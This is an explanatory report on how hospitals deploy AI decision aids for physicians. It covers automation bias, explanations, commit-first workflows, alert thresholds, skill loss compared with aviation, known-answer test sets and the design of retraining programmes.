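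A warning light can help or hurt, depending on how many of the AI's errors it flags. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 AI answers are wrong and that physicians catch 20 of them without a light. With the light, they catch 80% of the errors marked red but only 10% of the others, because they have relaxed. If the light turns red for 35 of the 50 errors, physicians catch about 30. If the models share most of the errors and the light turns red for only 10, physicians catch 12, fewer than they did without it. A hospital should therefore test a warning light on errors that the AI actually made in its own patients.

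### Explanations and heatmaps

Developers often add explanations so that physicians can judge whether the AI's reasoning makes sense. In medical imaging, the explanation is usually a heatmap. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated such explanations. Of the 33 studies that assessed clinicians' trust, 24 found that explanations increased it.

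The more rigorous studies found that heatmaps had little effect on accuracy. In one, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. In another, 45 emergency physicians used AI with heatmaps on real patients' chest X-rays and did not change their diagnoses. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong AI suggestions. The sharp drop in errors that Pesapane's six radiologists achieved with heatmaps therefore does not appear to be a general effect.

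A plausible reason is that heatmaps don't make checking much easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. A heatmap shows the radiologist where to look, but the radiologist still has to do the difficult part, which is deciding whether the spot is a cancer.

Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in showing similar past cases or giving evidence both for and against a diagnosis, because physicians then have to compare alternatives. The evidence is thin. Showing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9% in a study of 16 clinicians, and the study of arguments for and against had only 10. The largest study in favour of this kind of explanation compared trust and satisfaction among 118 non-experts. Some explanations improve accuracy a little. In *Dermatologist-like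 explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% with explanations, although 20 of them did worse with the explanations.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for LLMs. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a single diagnosis.

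The researchers conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists find its errors, but their data give little support for this. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning adopted 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses, compared with between 25% and 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75%). When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was either right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. Asking an LLM for its reasoning is still sensible if doing so produces better answers, but a hospital shouldn't count on it as a safeguard. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes that explanations in general change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell right from wrong.

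### Lists of options

In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists did less of the thinking when given a list of possible diagnoses than when given a single answer, although a list ought to leave more of it to them. When the first diagnosis on GPT-4's list was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases. A list with a short justification for each item may look as if someone has already considered the alternatives.

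Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with treatment in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They asked 228 US critical care physicians how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give in six difficult sepsis cases. Each physician saw either one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid, and also decided one case without AI. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice in advance.

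| What the AI showed | Physicians' choices that were optimal | Optimal choices if they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| Nothing | 47.1% | – |

No format was significantly better than working without AI, but a single recommendation was significantly better than a list of options to avoid. Physicians who saw one recommendation often adjusted it. When it was poor, they tended to choose a neighbouring treatment, such as slightly more fluid, and these treatments were much more likely to be optimal than those further from the recommendation. Physicians who saw options to consider tended to pick one of them whether the options were good or bad.

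A single recommendation may work better because the physician can compare it with their own plan and then return to the patient. With several options, the physician has to work out why they conflict. One participant complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". The participants were experienced physicians and the advice was often poor, so the result may not hold for trainees or for better AI.

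### Pauses and written reasons

Software can also interrupt a physician who is about to accept its advice. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function. Medicine used such interruptions before AI, for example in checklists and diagnostic time-outs. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which they reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. People often found the most effective interruptions the most frustrating.

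Interruptions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of interruption failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed especially among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking, who probably need them most.

There is little evidence that requiring physicians to write a reason for every AI answer they accept keeps them thinking. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), a study of students using AI feedback on their writing, found only one earlier test of written justification, which had combined it with other teaching. Physicians could also easily paste the same sentence into every record or ask the AI to write the reason.

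Interrupting physicians only when they disagree with the AI takes less time. In Liu and Wu's *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, 96 physicians diagnosed ten exam-style cases before seeing GPT-5.2's answer. One group of 24 was reminded of their responsibility whenever their diagnosis differed from the AI's. In that group, 71.7% of final diagnoses were correct, compared with 59.2% in a control group that got no reminder. Telling physicians at the start that they were fully responsible made almost no difference (59.6%).

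A gain of 12.5 points is surprisingly large for a short reminder, and the result needs repeating with more physicians. Liu and Wu also warn that the reminder may lose its effect as people get used to it. The reminder works only with commit-first, because the software needs the physician's answer to detect a disagreement. It never appears when the physician and the AI make the same mistake.

When physicians change their answer, asking them to select a reason with one click may be more useful than asking them to write a paragraph. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents re-read mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust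 in the AI. A hospital that records these reasons can see which physicians are re-examining the image and which are deferring to the AI.

### AI that shows doubt or stays silent

An AI can show a confidence level with each answer so that physicians can spend more time on the doubtful ones. This helps only if the confidence levels are accurate, so that about 80% of the answers labeled "80% certain" are right. When a wrong answer is labeled with high confidence, the label makes the error even harder to catch.

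Physicians can't rely on their own sense of doubt instead, because AI affects that too. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study of difficult eye cases in which clinicians became more confident after using an AI, even when it had led them to change a right answer to a wrong one. In about a third of the cases, confidence rose without justification. In Everett's trial, nearly all the physicians said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses.

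Showing the AI's uncertainty may also reduce algorithm aversion. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* cites an experiment in which people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make an error, even though it outperformed them. A wrong answer should damage trust less if it was marked as uncertain than if it was presented as certain.

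In a stricter version, the AI gives no answer when it is unsure. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and 60 of its 100 errors are among the 200 cases where it is least certain. If it gives no answer in those 200, its remaining 800 answers are 95% accurate. Physicians who are right in 80% of the 200 cases bring the total number of correct answers to 920, even if they accept every answer the AI gives. The arrangement helps only because the AI would have been right in 70% of those 200 cases, so there would be no benefit if the physicians were also right in only 70%.

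The software should also display a notice when it has not assessed a case. Readers in Taib's study missed cancers that the AI had not marked, so an empty screen can wrongly reassure a physician.

### Known-answer cases in live work

Like radiologists, airport baggage screeners look for something dangerous that almost never appears. Many airports use software that inserts an artificial image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. After the screener reports or misses the image, the software reveals that it was a test.

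A breast screening centre could do the same with old mammograms from women whose diagnosis is known, including cancers that its AI failed to mark. If a radiologist sees one real cancer missed by the AI in every 2,500 mammograms, planting one old case per 100 mammograms would add 25 cases to those 2,500. The planted cases would increase the reading work by 1% and give radiologists a reason to keep searching when the AI marks nothing.

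The results would also measure alertness, but gathering enough of them would take a long time. A radiologist would have to read 5,000 mammograms to encounter 50 planted cancers, and if they caught 30 of them, their true detection rate could be between about 46% and 74%. The centre could detect a decline across a whole department much sooner than in one radiologist.

Vinas and colleagues' experiments showed that feedback doesn't guarantee learning. But a planted case is easier to learn from than the outcomes in those experiments, because it shows the radiologist a specific cancer that they and the AI both missed.

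Radiologists may recognise planted cases from the style of the image or a missing history. They may also start calling back more healthy women because they expect more cancers, so the centre has to track false alarms. The software must keep every planted case out of real patients' records. If the AI is an LLM, the hospital should plant errors only in closed or fictitious cases, because false advice about a current patient could do harm before anyone corrects it.

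### Fewer alerts, and time to read

Every warning takes attention from the others. When most alerts are false, physicians learn to dismiss them quickly, which is known as alert fatigue. A hospital that wants physicians to think about alerts may have to accept fewer of them, even though the software will then miss more patients.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. At a low threshold, the software catches 18 of them and gives 98 false alarms, so about one alert in six is real. At a higher threshold, it catches 15 and gives 29 false alarms, so about one in three is real. If physicians act properly on 70% of the real alerts when there are 116 alerts in total, and on 95% when there are 44, they treat about 13 of the patients with sepsis at the low threshold and 14 at the higher one, even though the software catches fewer cases at the higher one. A hospital can find its best setting by measuring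 how physicians respond to alerts as well as how many cases the software catches.

The number of scans radiologists are assigned matters for the same reason. In Kim and colleagues' study of aneurysm detection, AI reduced the average time per brain scan from 179 to 136 seconds. *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* found that AI increased the median time from 107 to 122 seconds for a junior radiologist and from 89 to 103 for a senior one. A hospital that expects savings like those in Kim's study and adds a quarter more scans to every list may leave radiologists no time to check the AI's output. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists relied more on the AI when they were rushed.

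The hospital should measure reading times before it raises anyone's workload, and leave some of any time saved for difficult cases. It should also avoid software that accepts the AI's answer by default, because a busy physician will usually agree if disagreeing takes six clicks and agreeing takes none.

### One hospital's choices

A hospital that uses AI for urgent chest scans, breast screening and difficult diagnoses on its medical wards should choose a different arrangement for each.

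On the urgent scans, the AI looks for pulmonary embolism and moves scans with suspected clots to the top of the list. The radiologist clicks "clot", "no clot" or "unsure" before the AI's marks appear, which adds only a few seconds. A scan's place in the list still reveals what the AI found, so the radiologist's judgment isn't fully independent. The hospital accepts this because a large clot can kill within hours. If the radiologist and the AI still disagree once the marks are visible, a second radiologist looks at the scan, but doctors don't wait for that to treat an unstable patient.

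The number of second looks should fall over time, since radiologists in a study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues disagreed with far fewer of the AI's positive findings by the second year. To make sure the number isn't falling because radiologists have stopped checking, another radiologist re-reads a random sample of the scans each month without seeing the AI's results.

For breast screening, the hospital follows the Swedish trial in keeping the AI's marks visible from the start. The trial got its good results this way, although hiding the marks until the radiologist has finished might encourage a more careful search. The hospital also adds planted cases and breaks up long reading sessions. It does not ask for written reasons, because even 30 seconds per mammogram would add 50 minutes to a list of 100, nearly all of it spent on healthy women. If radiologists catch far fewer of the planted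 cancers with the AI's marks than without them, the hospital switches to hiding the marks during the first look.

For difficult diagnoses, the hospital chooses commit-first. For example, if a man has had three weeks of fever, weight loss and normal first tests, the physician writes down three possible diagnoses and the next test before opening the LLM's answer. The LLM receives the record without the physician's list, so it can't copy the list. It then gives its leading diagnosis, its reasoning and the findings that count against the diagnosis. A reminder to look again appears only if the physician and the LLM disagree.

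This takes a minute or two, little compared with the days the man may spend in hospital. The harder objection is that AI-first did better on diagnosis and next steps in Everett's trial. The hospital accepts that risk because its residents need the practice and because the trial's AI could see the physicians' answers. To limit the risk, senior physicians grade a sample of cases done in each order, without knowing which order was used. If commit-first still produces worse decisions after a few months, the hospital keeps it for a random fifth of cases and uses AI-first for the rest.

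## How can unaided skill be kept up and measured?

Commit-first gives physicians some practice during ordinary work, but no hospital can maintain every skill that way. AI-free practice, which is scheduled work or training with the AI switched off, takes time and may deprive some patients of the benefit of a better tool. So a hospital first has to decide which skills are worth maintaining.

### Choosing which skills to keep

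Five questions help with that decision: whether physicians need the skill when the AI is down, whether they need it to notice the AI's errors, how fast it fades, how long it takes to regain, and how bad a failure would be. The table applies these questions to finding polyps, reading an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and calculating drug doses. The answers about fading and regaining are mostly informed guesses, because researchers have rarely measured either in physicians who use AI.

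| | Polyp detection | ECG reading | Drug-dose calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do physicians need it when the AI is down? | Rarely at once, since most colonoscopies can wait | Yes, because a heart attack can't wait | Yes, on every ward |
| Do they need it to notice the AI's errors? | Yes, because the AI leaves no mark on a growth it misses | Yes, because someone has to look at the tracing itself | They need a sense of the right size of dose |
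| How fast does it fade? | Disputed | Probably faster for rare patterns than common ones | Probably slowly |
| How long does it take to regain? | Days if the problem is effort, perhaps months if it is ability | Probably weeks or months | Hours |
| How bad is a failure? | A cancer may appear years later | The patient may die within hours | A tenfold overdose can kill |

Endoscopists should keep up their skill at detecting polyps mainly because, on an ordinary day, only they can catch what the software missed. Outages are less of a concern because a clinic can postpone colonoscopies. Anyone who treats emergencies should stay able to recognise a heart attack and the dangerous rhythms on an ECG, but can leave subtler patterns to the AI and to cardiologists.

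Physicians can probably stop practicing exact dose calculations if they keep the habit of estimating. A child who weighs 12 kg and needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram should get 180 mg, so 1,800 mg on the screen ought to look wrong immediately. A pharmacist or a printed table can provide the exact dose during an outage.

Some skills can lapse without much harm. Robert Wachter's loss of map-reading skill matters little because phones seldom fail and a wrong turn wastes only minutes. In surgery, newer techniques cover many of the complications for which Nabil Chehade's surgeons once needed open operations. A hospital can let a skill lapse if something else covers the failures. Most diagnostic AI has no such backup yet, and Wachter told the AAMC that physicians must stay sharp because the tools aren't always available.

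Individual physicians are unlikely to make this choice well on their own. A commentary in Physicians Practice (2026) points out that the more reliably an AI does a task, the less reason a clinician has to stay able to do it, and that this becomes an acute problem when the AI fails. Lynn Wu of the Wharton School argues that keeping skills up also matters because AI learns from human data, so if people get worse at a task, the AI will too (Rogelberg, 2025, *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse at spotting*). This risk is real for an AI trained on physicians' readings but smaller for one trained on biopsy results, which don't depend on how well anyone read the scan.

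### Which skills pilots lose

The evidence about which skills fade under automation is better for pilots than for physicians. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours in a simulator and removed the automation piece by piece.

The 16 pilots first flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. Most could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft, although only two said they ever practised with both off. The pilots then flew without the navigation computer, using an older radio method that all of them had trained in thoroughly but none still practised. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning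 the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

Nearly all the pilots could still tune the radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next. Similarly, when the researchers disabled the warning system and made an altimeter give false readings, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better than the rest, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

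The pilots also reported thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the navigation computer on, compared with 5% without it. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow along while the computer navigates keep the skill better. That may be right, but with 16 pilots it is hard to rule out that weaker navigators also daydream more. The study also didn't test the same pilots earlier, so it can't show how much skill each had lost.

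Steering a colonoscope and scanning the bowel wall are much like flying by hand, while working through a diagnosis over several days and noticing when the plan no longer fits the patient are more like navigation. If the parallel holds, physicians who let an LLM do their diagnostic reasoning stand to lose more skill than endoscopists who use a detection aid. Nearly all the measurements so far, however, come from endoscopists.

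### Practising with the AI off

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, wants airline pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights. Its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) says airlines should encourage this when conditions permit, at least periodically for a whole departure and arrival. The captain decides case by case, considering the weather, traffic, time of day and crew's experience. The FAA advises against blanket rules such as "never at night". It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number.

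Medicine has no such evidence for AI-free practice either. A quota can still be set without it. Britain's breast screening programme, for example, requires readers to report 5,000 cases a year, a figure that originally came from expert opinion.

The colonoscopy studies give reason to be cautious about recommending a specific amount of AI-free practice. The Japanese endoscopists worked without AI in half their rooms for three years and their unaided detection held up, which is consistent with AI-free practice preserving skill. But the Polish endoscopists did 648 colonoscopies without AI and 734 with it, and their unaided detection rate fell. If the AI caused that fall, doing nearly half of their work unaided didn't prevent it, and few hospitals would schedule close to that much. No trial has yet shown that AI-free practice prevents skill loss in physicians.

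If a hospital does try practice without AI, it has to turn off all of the AI's help. Eleven of the 16 pilots in Casner's study sometimes flew without the autopilot, but nearly all of them left the flight director on, and the researchers doubt that this maintains instrument-scanning skill. Similarly, a radiologist who hides the AI's marks but reads cases from a list the AI sorted by urgency is still getting some of its help.

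The aviation comparison is weakest on harm. A pilot flying by hand in clear weather can switch the autopilot back on within seconds, so passengers lose nothing, but an endoscopist working without AI may miss an adenoma that AI would have helped find. In the randomized trials, detection aids raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If an endoscopist who would get that average gain did 60 of 600 yearly colonoscopies without AI, about five more patients a year would leave with no adenoma found than if AI had been used. Most of the missed adenomas would be small and harmless, but those patients would benefit from the unaided practice only if it improved their endoscopist's later work.

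Hospitals can avoid much of this downside. With still images, physicians can commit to their own reading before seeing the AI's, which gives them practice without depriving the patient of the AI's reading. In colonoscopy, the software could analyse the video silently and, at the end of each stretch of bowel, show the endoscopist what they had passed over, while it is still easy to go back. Where neither is possible, the FAA's approach of choosing easy conditions applies reasonably well, which here would mean a low-risk patient, an unhurried list and a colleague nearby.

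If endoscopists decide which patients to examine without AI, they will probably pick straightforward ones, and their results will reflect that choice as well as their skill. A hospital that wants to track skill using cases done without AI has to pick them at random from the patients for whom it considers working without AI acceptable.

### Simulators and outage drills

Practice in easy conditions doesn't prepare anyone for rare emergencies, so airlines use simulators. FAA's *§ 121.441 Proficiency checks* (2008) requires a captain to have passed a proficiency check within the past 12 months and to have completed either a check or a simulator course within the past six. The version in force since March 2019, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 121.441 Proficiency checks*, keeps both intervals. Because a captain can meet the six-month requirement with training, the common claim that airline pilots must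 pass a simulator test every six months, repeated in the AAMC article, slightly overstates the rule. eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* (2026) also requires pilots to have done a minimum amount of flying in the preceding 90 days.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) warns that many of the exercises pilots must fly by hand are so familiar that they may not measure underlying skill. It recommends adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic throttle or guidance from air traffic control. It also recommends that airlines plan how pilots will regain their skills after an absence, and hospitals could do the same for physicians returning from long leave. The recommendations aren't binding, and they come from analyses of accidents and incidents and from expert groups rather than from trials.

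A good flight simulator reproduces the cockpit almost completely, but a mannequin is a much poorer copy of a patient. Its skin doesn't turn grey, and its abdomen doesn't feel like one with a perforated bowel. This matters most for physical examination and procedures, and hardly at all for reading scans, because an old mammogram looks just like a new one on the usual screen. Diagnostic reasoning is somewhere in between, because a computer can present a case in stages and require the physician to ask for each result. Casner and colleagues point to good evidence that computer-based simulators can keep up the mental skills of flying, so the cheapest kind of simulator may suit the skills most at risk.

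An outage drill tests the department as well as the physician. For one shift, a hospital switches off its sepsis alerts or scan triage while extra staff watch for harm. The hospital sees whether people know the fallback, including whether nurses go back to checking pulse and temperature on a schedule and whether anyone knows which scans to read first. The drill should produce a list of things to fix, such as a missing paper form or a night shift with nobody who can read an ECG confidently.

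Drills also need to cover an AI that keeps running but is wrong. Rogelberg describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which 228 people died. Ice disrupted the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew followed faulty directions from the flight director. Casner's team gave their pilots a related failure by blocking the sensors. Fifteen of the 16 followed the false airspeed until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off four or more times. A hospital could run a similar drill with a fictitious patient whose weight was entered in pounds instead of kilograms. The hospital should score what the physician does after noticing that the dose looks odd, because Casner's pilots were good at noticing problems but much less reliable at checking them.

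### Test sets with known answers

Breast screening in Britain already has a national skills test, PERFORMS, which every mammogram reader must take. Twice a year, readers assess 60 mammograms showing a mixture of difficult cancers, harmless abnormalities and normal breasts. The organisers know the right answers, so each reader learns how many cancers they found and how many healthy women they would have called back.

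Mammography readers' test scores are related to their performance in real screening. *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test* (Chen and James, 2020) compared readers' test scores with their screening results. Readers whose test scores marked them as outliers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in screening, compared with 7.9 for everyone else. Test scores also differ with experience. In *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016), 59 new readers found 72% of the cancers in one test set, while 726 more experienced readers found 86%.

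Taking the test may also improve performance. In October 2021 the organisers offered an extra set designed to help readers recognise features that don't need a recall. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*, followed 317 readers who took the regular sets before and after the extra one, and found a significantly lower recall rate afterwards. The study had no comparison group of readers who skipped the extra set, so other changes over the same period could explain some of the fall.

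PERFORMS predates widespread use of AI in screening, and nobody has shown that taking it protects readers from losing skill to AI. It is mainly useful here as a constant measure while screening practice changes. Organisers can also run an AI on the same cases. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, funded by the AI company Lunit, did this with 600 PERFORMS cases. Organisers could then build a set from only the cancers the AI misses and test whether readers still find them unaided.

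Sixty cases are too few to measure one reader precisely. If 30 are cancers and a reader finds 24, the reader's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. One 60-case set can identify a reader who is far below the rest, but detecting a gradual decline takes several years of sets.

### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

Krzysztof Budzyń and Marcin Romańczyk, who led the Polish study, told GI & Hepatology News that endoscopists can catch changes early by monitoring their own detection rates with and without AI. For one endoscopist, the arithmetic is discouraging. The number of procedures needed in each period to detect a fall from rate *p₁* to rate *p₂* is roughly:

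n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real fall. Detecting the Polish drop in ADR, from 28.4% to 22.4%, takes about 820 procedures before and 820 after. Because the difference is squared, detecting a three-point fall, to 25.4%, takes roughly four times as many procedures, about 3,400 in each period.

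Over 100 procedures, an endoscopist with a true ADR of 28.4% will usually record a rate between about 20% and 37% because of chance alone. The 19 Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 unaided procedures each before AI was introduced and 34 afterwards, so their individual changes mean very little. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University, told GI & Hepatology News that his own rate could vary by 8% or more in a sample that small.

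If an endoscopist again does 60 unaided colonoscopies a year, collecting 820 would take nearly 14 years. Ten such endoscopists together would take about 16 months, so a department can track its combined rate even though individual endoscopists can't track their own. Comparing each endoscopist with their own earlier rate before combining the results keeps the average from shifting when someone with a high rate goes on leave. Even with that adjustment, a 20-point drop by one of the ten would lower the combined rate by only two points if the others held steady.

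Old records make this quicker. A department with records of many thousands of colonoscopies from before it bought the AI knows its starting rate almost exactly, so it needs only about 420 new unaided procedures to detect the six-point fall. The ten endoscopists would take between eight and nine months to perform them. The patients must be similar in both periods, which was the weak point of the Polish comparison. A hospital that didn't measure unaided performance before switching on the AI can't obtain that baseline later.

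Longer windows also delay detection, so a department that waits 16 months for a clear answer may have worked below its old standard for most of that time. A running total like the one the Japanese centre used can reveal a large drop sooner, but it will raise false alarms if the department checks many people often. With 20 endoscopists and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, an average of one per round will look worse by chance. The department should therefore review recordings after a warning before drawing conclusions about skill.

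To show a loss of skill, unaided detection rates also have to be compared with earlier unaided rates, rather than with aided ones. A widening gap between aided and unaided detection could mean that the endoscopists have got worse or that the company has improved its software.

Test sets need far fewer cases because the organisers can make sure most of them contain something to find. The Polish drop was about a fifth of the starting rate. If an endoscopist spots 80% of the adenomas in a set of recorded clips, a drop of a fifth would bring that down to 64%, and the same formula gives about 120 clips per test. The test also needs some clips of normal bowel, so that nobody scores well by calling everything a growth. At about a minute per clip, it would take an afternoon.

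In breast screening, a test is almost the only way to detect a decline in a reader's unaided skill. Suppose a reader's detection rate fell from 7.9 to 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, the gap that Chen and James found between ordinary readers and outliers. Showing this from the reader's own screening results would take about 240,000 mammograms before the drop and another 240,000 after it. At 5,000 mammograms a year, each set would take 48 years.

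But people try harder in a test than at the end of a long list of cases, so a good score doesn't rule out careless everyday work. Departments that have the resources should use test sets to measure each physician's ability, and pool physicians' unaided results from real patients to measure everyday habits.

### What hospitals were doing in 2026

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October 2026 that hospitals were putting safeguards in place to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. Banner Health, a US hospital system, examines every AI tool before trainees use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). Its president of academic delivery warned that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. Screening tools in advance is sensible, but it can't show how a year of use affects anyone's unaided performance.

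*AI in medicine* (2026), a scoping review of deskilling among physicians, recommends monitoring competence and training people both with and without AI. Hospitals seem to have been slow to do this. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of AI in clinical use. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI after launch. Some of those hospitals may have had one without reporting it, but a hospital that doesn't routinely check its AI after launch is unlikely to routinely check its physicians' unaided skill.

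## What would a retraining programme for practising physicians contain?

An AI literacy course teaches physicians how AI systems work and how they go wrong. Physicians may well know more afterwards, but there is no good evidence that they become better at catching a wrong answer about a particular patient. A retraining programme therefore has to include practice on the software their department uses, with cases that the software gets wrong.

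### What AI literacy courses teach and change

A typical course covers the basics of machine learning, why good data matters, how to read an AI's performance figures, its limits and biases, and what these mean for patients. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, suggest this list for endoscopists, but say nobody has defined the minimum an endoscopist needs to know. They suspect that experience with a specific tool matters more than theory.

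The 20-hour course in the Pakistani trials covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, physicians had to practise prompting and evaluation, and they needed at least 10 hours of such training to enter the trial. LUMS, the Lahore university behind the trials, says the course also covered how to recognise when the AI is wrong, so the physicians who later accepted planted errors had already studied AI errors.

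A course can change what physicians know, how confident they feel, how they use the AI, and how many of its errors they catch. A quiz can measure knowledge and a questionnaire can measure confidence, but measuring how many errors physicians catch requires a test that includes wrong AI answers.

The evidence on how training changes use is indirect. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial that Qazi's team ran before the one with planted errors. All the participants took the training, and the researchers then randomly gave some of them access to GPT-4o. Among the 58 who finished, those with the LLM averaged 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it averaged 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), and the LLM didn't make physicians measurably slower or faster.

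The Pakistani trial can't show what its course added, because everyone in it took the course. In Goh's US trial, which didn't require a course, GPT-4 made almost no difference, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that LLM support may work better when physicians also receive AI literacy training. But the trials also differed in other ways. Physicians with an LLM scored about the same in both (a mean of 71% in Pakistan and a median of 76% in the US), while those without one scored 43% in Pakistan and 74% in the US. The Pakistani physicians therefore had far more room to improve, and they used a newer model.

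The LLM alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who could use it. After 20 hours of training, physicians still underused good advice in one trial and accepted bad advice in the next. They might have done worse without the course, but their trust was still not calibrated to the quality of the advice.

Training on a specific tool doesn't guarantee a benefit either. Before the Norwegian colonoscopy study, Pedersen and colleagues gave all 13 endoscopists standard training in assessing polyps and using the detection aid, but the aid didn't help the experienced group find more polyps. Mori and colleagues report that no study, in endoscopy or elsewhere, has tested training aimed specifically at improving how people interact with AI.

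### Why knowing that AI errs isn't enough

Suppose an AI that looks for fractures is wrong about 50 of every 1,000 X-rays. A physician who knows only this figure has the same small reason to doubt every answer. Checking all 1,000 X-rays as if the AI were wrong would use up most of the time the AI saves, and few people could keep it up.

Suppose the AI misreads 50 of 1,000 X-rays, and 30 of those errors are among the 100 X-rays of patients with thin bones. Its error rate is then 30% for these patients and about 2% for the others. A physician who knows this can look much harder at those 100 X-rays and have a chance of catching most of the errors. General courses can't teach this because the pattern depends on the product and on the hospital's patients.

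Even physicians who are suspicious of the software need the skill to see a fracture it missed and the willingness to overrule it. A lecture doesn't teach them that skill or give them practice in overruling the software. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations before using a chatbot on cases, but they still couldn't reliably tell whether it was helping or harming them. Practising physicians may get more from such a lecture because they know more medicine, but nobody has shown that they do.

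### Listing the tools and setting the standard

A hospital can use the evidence on automation bias, feedback and skills testing to design a better programme. No trial has tested the programme described here, and its hours and intervals are based on judgment.

The department first lists every AI tool its physicians use, including any LLM they open on their own phones. For each tool, it records the version, the task, the users, and what happens when the tool is down. The department can't train physicians on a tool it doesn't know about, and physicians may not realise that a scanner or a record system contains AI.

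The next step is to write down what a physician must be able to do with each tool. Each standard should be specific enough to test, unlike "understands the limitations of AI". For the fracture AI, the standard might be that an emergency physician finds most of the fractures the AI misses, dismisses most of its false marks, and rarely changes a correct answer. For an LLM, it might be that a ward physician can open a cited source, find the relevant passage and say whether it supports the recommendation for this patient.

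The standard should also cover doing the task without AI. Mori's curriculum requires basic competence in ordinary endoscopy before any use of AI, and 93% of those who voted agreed with this requirement. The authors acknowledge that no direct evidence supports it. It is still reasonable, because someone who can't assess a polyp has no basis for rejecting the software's assessment.

### Testing with and without the AI

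Each physician then takes a test before any teaching, so that the hospital can see what the teaching changes. For the fracture AI, this could be 60 X-rays read alone and another 60 of similar difficulty read with the AI. Half the physicians should start with the AI and half without it, and the hospital should also vary which set each physician reads with the AI. Otherwise, an easier set or practice during the first half could look like an effect of the AI.

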